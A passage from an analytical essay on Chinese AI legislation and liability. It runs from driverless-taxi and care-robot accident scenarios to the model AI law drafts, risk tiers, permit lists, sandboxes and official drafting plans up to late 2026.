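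Suppose a statute treated the taxi as a legal subject for road accidents only. The pedestrian would sue the taxi, and the insurers would pay the same 700,000 yuan as before. The other 300,000 would come from the taxi's own property. If the taxi kept its fares and had 50,000 yuan in its account, 250,000 would go unpaid. If the law made the taxi company guarantee the debt, the pedestrian would recover the full amount, but the company would cover the shortfall, and it is the same company that pays under the Pudong rules.

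Supporters of personality for self-driving cars have proposed treating the car as the responsible "driver", with its own claims against designers, manufacturers, sellers and users. This would give the victim a single defendant, but the Pudong rules already do that, and the taxi company's staff would still have to hire the lawyers and decide whether to sue the software firm. For public transport, supporters have also suggested a fund that makes the industry jointly liable. This could well help victims of an uninsured or bankrupt operator, but Feng Jie's point about compensation funds applies to it too.

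### Presumed fault in the Model AI Law

Scholars who want a comprehensive AI law have looked for one rule to cover cars, care robots and chatbots. One attempt is Article 66 of the 2023 Model AI Law, which sets a presumption of fault for developers and providers. Their duties under the law, in DigiChina's translation, include testing the system before release, monitoring risks, and keeping the system traceable so that the cause of an accident can be found.

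Read literally, Article 66's presumption applies only if the business has breached a duty, and the text does not make the business prove that it complied. The pedestrian might therefore have to show that the software firm tested the system badly, which is most of what they would need to prove fault without the presumption. China's Personal Information Protection Law has no such condition, so a business whose handling of personal data causes harm is liable unless it proves that it was not at fault.

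For the taxi accident, Article 66 would add a possible claim against the software firm. It would give the pedestrian a weaker claim against the taxi company than the traffic rules do, because the company could avoid liability by proving that it had been careful. The draft does not specify how Article 66 would fit with the stricter rules on products and vehicles. If it replaced them, victims of AI accidents could have less protection than victims of ordinary ones.

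*人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, an article on liability for AI in use, proposes liability rules that vary with risk. High-risk AI would carry liability without fault, limited-risk AI a presumption of fault, and low-risk AI ordinary fault liability. The provider or the user, rather than the developer, would be the first to pay, depending on whether the AI was a product or a service. A driverless taxi would presumably be high-risk, so the result would be close to that under the traffic rules.

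Wu objects that calling an activity "high-risk" is not enough to justify strict liability, because a legal risk is different from a mere danger. The objection has some force for software whose risk category depends on a regulator's list, but less for the taxi, since Chinese law already puts most of the cost of hitting a blameless pedestrian on the vehicle's side, whether a person or software is driving. The choice between these proposals would matter more for the care robot, because the neighbour has no traffic law to rely on.

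The later version of the model law moves towards protecting some defendants. In *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, issued in June 2025, Zhou, Cao and colleagues introduce a "safe harbor" for liability arising from generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. They present it as a balance between innovation and accountability, especially where causation is uncertain. A safe harbour usually protects a business that has taken specified precautions, even if harm follows. Someone like Liang would then have to argue about whether the chatbot company took those precautions, and a false answer alone might not be enough to win.

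## Whether and how China should write an AI law

A safe harbour for chatbot companies would have to be written into a statute, and China has no comprehensive AI law. Its rules on AI are spread across statutes and ministry rules. In Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026), an interview about AI legislation, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences starts with the Civil Code and the Criminal Law, which are general laws that also apply to AI. The Personal Information Protection Law covers much of the data that AI systems use, and legislators have added AI clauses to the Cybersecurity Law. Below these statutes, ministries have issued rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes.

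### Chen's "thrilling leap"

The subtitle of Chen's 2026 paper calls AI legislation a "thrilling leap" (惊险的跳跃). The phrase comes from the Chinese translation of Marx's *Capital*, where the leap is the sale of a commodity. If nobody buys the commodity, the producer loses the money already spent on making it.

A legislature is in a similar position, since it has to finish a law before anyone knows whether the law will fit the AI systems it will apply to. Chen may well have this in mind, but his title does not show how he explains the danger or what he recommends. He could want legislators to wait, or to pass a law that is easier to amend. The title also does not show his views on risk grading, official standards or trial zones.

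The 2018 paper offers a hint, if Chen wrote it. Its abstract already raises the problem of legal categories falling behind the technology, and it proposes a narrow legal fiction partly to prepare for future AI. But someone who prefers small exceptions in private law could still want a large regulatory statute.

### How a law can be out of date from the start

The European Union nearly had the problem described in Chen's title. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that based most duties on the purpose a company intended for its system. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and a model that can write poems, software and medical advice has no single purpose. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models before they adopted the Act in 2024. If they had finished two years earlier, the Act would have had no rules designed for an important new class of AI products.

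Numerical thresholds in a law can become outdated, just as definitions can. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. As computing gets cheaper, more models exceed that threshold, and better methods may let a smaller model cause the same harm. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold without a new law.

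Chinese scholars have had to revise their drafts just as quickly. The Model AI Law's research group issued version 1.0 in August 2023 and had reached version 3.0 by June 2025. Academics can reissue a draft whenever they like, but the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress normally reads a bill three times before voting on it.

### Whether to wait

In Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026), several experts describe the timing problem as a "Collingridge dilemma", after the British scholar David Collingridge. Governments can change a technology's course fairly easily early on, when they can't yet foresee the harm, but by the time they can see it, change has become expensive. For example, a rule for care robots would cost little while a company is testing fifty of them. Once a million households depend on the robots, the same rule might force an expensive recall, though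 legislators could then use accident records to decide what the rule should be.

Mei Xiaying (2025) argues in *人工智能立法的基本问题* that the time is not yet fully ripe for a unified AI law. Mei gives three reasons: lawmakers are still changing their basic approach to legislation, law can respond to technology only partially and late, and a unified law for a new field has to be both novel and systematic. Mei would base such a law on deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between humans and machines, which develop together.

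The demand for novelty is the most persuasive of these. A statute that repeated the existing rules on privacy, products and torts with "AI" inserted would add little and create new disputes about which version applies. The point about delay is a weaker reason to wait, because the law will presumably still be late in ten years.

Zhi also wants separate laws first and a unified law when conditions are ready. Zhi thinks AI applications differ so much that a statute covering all of them could end up as empty principles, while narrow rules can be precise. Court cases and local experiments would meanwhile provide material for the later law. Zhi would time that law by how well legislators understand AI's own patterns of development, its uses in industry, and the performance of existing regulation. It is hard to see how anyone could tell when legislators understood these well enough, particularly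 AI's patterns of development, because the technology might change again before they had understood its last change.

Narrow rules have had some success. Measures in force since September 2025 require visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden ones in the file's metadata. Procuratorate Daily reports that in one case of cross-border fake news, a university team working on the case found that tracing those responsible took 12 hours, down from an earlier average of 72. This is a single case, and the newspaper adds that plenty of AI content online still has no label.

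Yao Xu recommends continuing the current approach in Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). Yao observes that the wider effects of something new may take about ten years to appear, and wants legislators to move "fast in small steps".

The best argument against relying on small rules is their low legal rank. The 2023 measures on generative AI forbid providers to infringe intellectual property when they train models. But Zeng Lin, a lawyer who spoke to Procuratorate Daily, points out that these are only departmental rules and that the Copyright Law has no clause on training. A court can use the measures to decide how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct basis for finding that it infringed copyright. Ministries therefore cannot settle the question with such rules, however quickly they write them. Zhi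 accepts part of this argument and would eventually raise the legal rank of the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment.

In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, Wang Yi (2026) wants China to enact a dedicated AI law. Wang objects that the existing scattered rules leave some matters unregulated and regulate others twice. Even Liu Yanhong, who in 2019 criticized AI legal research for inventing false problems, told Procuratorate Daily that legislation should govern the whole chain from data to algorithms to content.

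So the case for a statute is stronger for some problems than for others. The neighbour with the broken wrist can already sue under the Civil Code, though with some difficulty, but probably only national legislation, or a court interpreting it, can give an answer to an author whose novel is in a training set.

### A list of activities that need a permit

The Model AI Law, in the 2023 version that DigiChina published in English, requires permits for AI activities on a "negative list". Activities off the list need no permit, but the law's other duties still apply. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, the model law also provides for a dedicated AI regulator and separate obligations for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products.

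Suppose the list included robots that physically handle frail people. A care robot that only fetches things and orders supplies would not be on the list, so the software firm could release it at once. Before sending out an update that let the robot lift the elderly woman out of bed, the firm would need a permit. The regulator would have to decide whether to approve the robot as a whole or only that version of the software. If it approved only that version, the firm might need permission for every later update, including one that fixed a dangerous fault.

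This design is attractive because it lets officials concentrate on a few dangerous activities and leave everyone else alone. If the statute lets the regulator write the list, the regulator can update it without waiting for the legislature. This keeps the statute from becoming outdated, although the list itself still can. A list of activities also suits AI agents poorly, because their users keep finding new things for them to do. And a regulator that can change the list quickly can surprise businesses, for instance by adding a type of robot a month before its launch.

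In October 2026 Zhejiang University's law school and three research institutes published version 1.0 of a newer rival expert draft, shaped by businesses' complaints about such procedures. Scholars interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026) said that the draft protects users through specific provisions while addressing duplicate compliance work, excessive procedures before launch and the burden on smaller companies.

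### A law of general provisions

In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?), Zhang Linghan (2024) proposes a law in the style of general provisions (总则式). It would aim to promote development, put human beings first in its design, and let lawmakers complete the system gradually. Chinese legislators took this approach with civil law, passing the general provisions in 2017 and the full Civil Code in 2020.

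For the care robot, a law of this type might require providers to keep their systems reasonably safe, and might name the authority responsible for home robots. A technical standard would then set how fast a robot may reverse down a hallway and how far from a person it must stop. When sensors improved, engineers could revise the standard without changing the statute.

Zhi's worry about empty principles applies here. If nobody had written the standard by the time the robot hit the neighbour, a court applying "reasonably safe" would face much the same question as under ordinary tort law. General provisions last longer partly because they specify less, so their value depends on how quickly officials add the details.

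Zhang also helped to lead the 2024 scholars' draft, which is more specific in places. It would allow developers to train models on copyrighted material in most cases and would protect the intellectual property in content that people create with AI's help. The training clause would settle, largely in developers' favour, a question that Zeng says the Copyright Law leaves open. Authors might dislike this, but a general principle of balance between creators and developers would only have left the dispute to the courts.

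Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, propose combining both kinds of provision in a law with a general part and specific parts. They also want it to set a clear safety floor, so that officials cannot treat every issue as a security matter and hold back industry. Dai Xin of Peking University, in the same Legal Daily interview as Zhi, wants the law to concentrate on two frameworks. One would identify the social values and interests that everyone in the industry must attend to, and the other would settle who decides each matter and by what procedure. The second may be the part of any AI law that stays useful longest, because a provision on who sets the reversing speed, for example, would still apply whatever robots can do by 2030.

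The drafters also disagree about the law's purpose. Yang Jianjun, another leader of the 2024 draft, gives safety and development equal weight in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible. Wang Yi thinks attempts to balance efficiency, safety and innovation have failed, and would make trust the central purpose because it can unite the other three. But trust does not remove the conflicts. If the care robot records video all day, the neighbour can prove how the accident happened, but the woman loses her privacy at home. Each could say they need their preferred rule to trust the robot.

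### Risk tiers and their critics

The EU's AI Act is the best-known example of risk-based governance, in which duties grow with the risk of a system or use. It bans some uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems and lighter ones on limited-risk systems, and leaves minimal-risk systems mostly unregulated. Companies can find out their duties before launch, and those duties apply before anyone is hurt, whereas tort law usually applies only after an injury.

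Deciding which tier a system belongs to is difficult because the same AI may control functions with different risks. The care robot risks some of the woman's money when it orders detergent, but it can injure someone when it reverses down the hallway. A law that graded the whole robot by its most dangerous function would put heavy duties on its shopping software too. If the law graded each function separately, the software firm would have to show where one function ended and the next began, which is hard when a single model does everything.

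*人工智能风险的法律规制* calls the EU AI Act's risk tiers unscientific and rigid, and attributes this to the attempt to regulate all AI risk uniformly. It recommends regulating by scenario, with rules that apply mainly to whoever uses AI in a particular setting or to the product that contains it. Providers of the underlying AI systems would face state regulation over national security and major public safety, and would otherwise regulate themselves. Tort law would address risks that arise in the market, after harm occurs. The article would treat public authorities separately from businesses.

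Under this approach, the care company and the robot's manufacturer would have to follow rules for home-care robots, while the company that trained the language model inside would have few duties. This seems sensible where the same model also writes birthday cards for other customers. It is less convincing where one flaw in the model affects hundreds of products, because each user sees only its own accidents. Relying on tort law also assumes that victims can win, but the neighbour would again have to get evidence from the software firm.

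Another article, *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (The Basic Path for AI Legislation), shares the doubts about sorting risks but also makes the opposite objection, that risk management lets some harm happen. Since the method aims to reduce risk to an acceptable level, a company can complete every assessment for its tier and still injure people. The article therefore proposes that the law create new rights for people affected by AI, worded abstractly enough to apply in different settings.

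*中國人工智能立法*, a June 2026 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, traces many AI risks to one cause, a mismatch between 能 (roughly, the power to do things) and 智 (roughly, intelligence or understanding). It proposes that the law match both to the task instead of working through a list of risks. A care robot that is strong enough to lift a person but can't recognise a cry of pain would fail this test for lifting people but might pass it for carrying laundry. This describes the danger better than the label "high-risk" does. But a regulator would still need to measure the robot's understanding, and a test for that could go out of date even faster than a list of risks.

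Zhou Guangquan, a vice-chair of the national legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, was reluctant to draw on the EU's risk-based approach, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). But Legal 500 describes the 2024 scholars' draft as risk-based, so the approach still has influential academic supporters.

### Trials before national rules

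*论人工智能立法的基本路径* also recommends experimental governance through regulatory sandboxes and delegated legislation. In a sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies try a product under supervision and relaxes some of the usual rules. Under delegated legislation, the statute authorises another body to write and change the detailed rules.

A district could, for example, let the care company place robots in two hundred flats for a year. The company would insure them, report every collision and stop the trial if injuries passed an agreed number. If most collisions happened while robots were reversing, the regulator would have a reason to limit their reversing speed and some data for choosing the limit. The regulator would learn less about rare accidents, such as fatal ones, because two hundred robots might not cause any during the trial.

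China already makes rules this way. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, studied automated driving and financial AI and found that local pilots led to national standards. Pudong's rules on driverless cars date from 2022, and the national legislature first read its traffic-law amendment in August 2026. A four-year gap is reasonable for cars, which change slowly, but AI agents have changed so much in that time that a trial of 2022 agents would offer little guidance on those of 2026.

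### Official drafting at the end of 2026

The State Council announced in May 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. In April 2025, however, Zhou Guangquan told a forum in Beijing that the legislature saw no urgent need for a comprehensive law. By December, Shi Jianzhong, a senior government adviser, was pressing for legislation on AI's "healthy development", according to MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025).

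Two official plans of May 11, 2026 adopted that phrase, but the commitments differed. The State Council promised in its plan to speed up comprehensive legislation, Legal Daily reported. In its plan, the legislature's Standing Committee told the bodies concerned to get on with research and drafting, but set no date for its own review, which will be scheduled as circumstances allow.

The government has since repeated its promise. 信報's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, told a press conference in the summer that the commission would speed up the AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on November 3 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, promised faster work on "foundational" and comprehensive legislation. Wang also promised separate legislation on data,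 computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin noted that China still had no unified national law on AI, and Legal 500's 2026 guide reports that the authorities have not published an official draft.

Wang's statement suggests that officials no longer think they must choose between a comprehensive law and separate laws. A foundational statute supplemented by narrower ones would be closer to Zhang Linghan's general provisions than to a complete code, although Wang's wording is too vague to rule out a longer law. Under such a system, a technical standard would probably set the care robot's reversing speed. The neighbour's claim would still be based on the Civil Code, unless the drafters added a liability clause like Article 66 of the model law.
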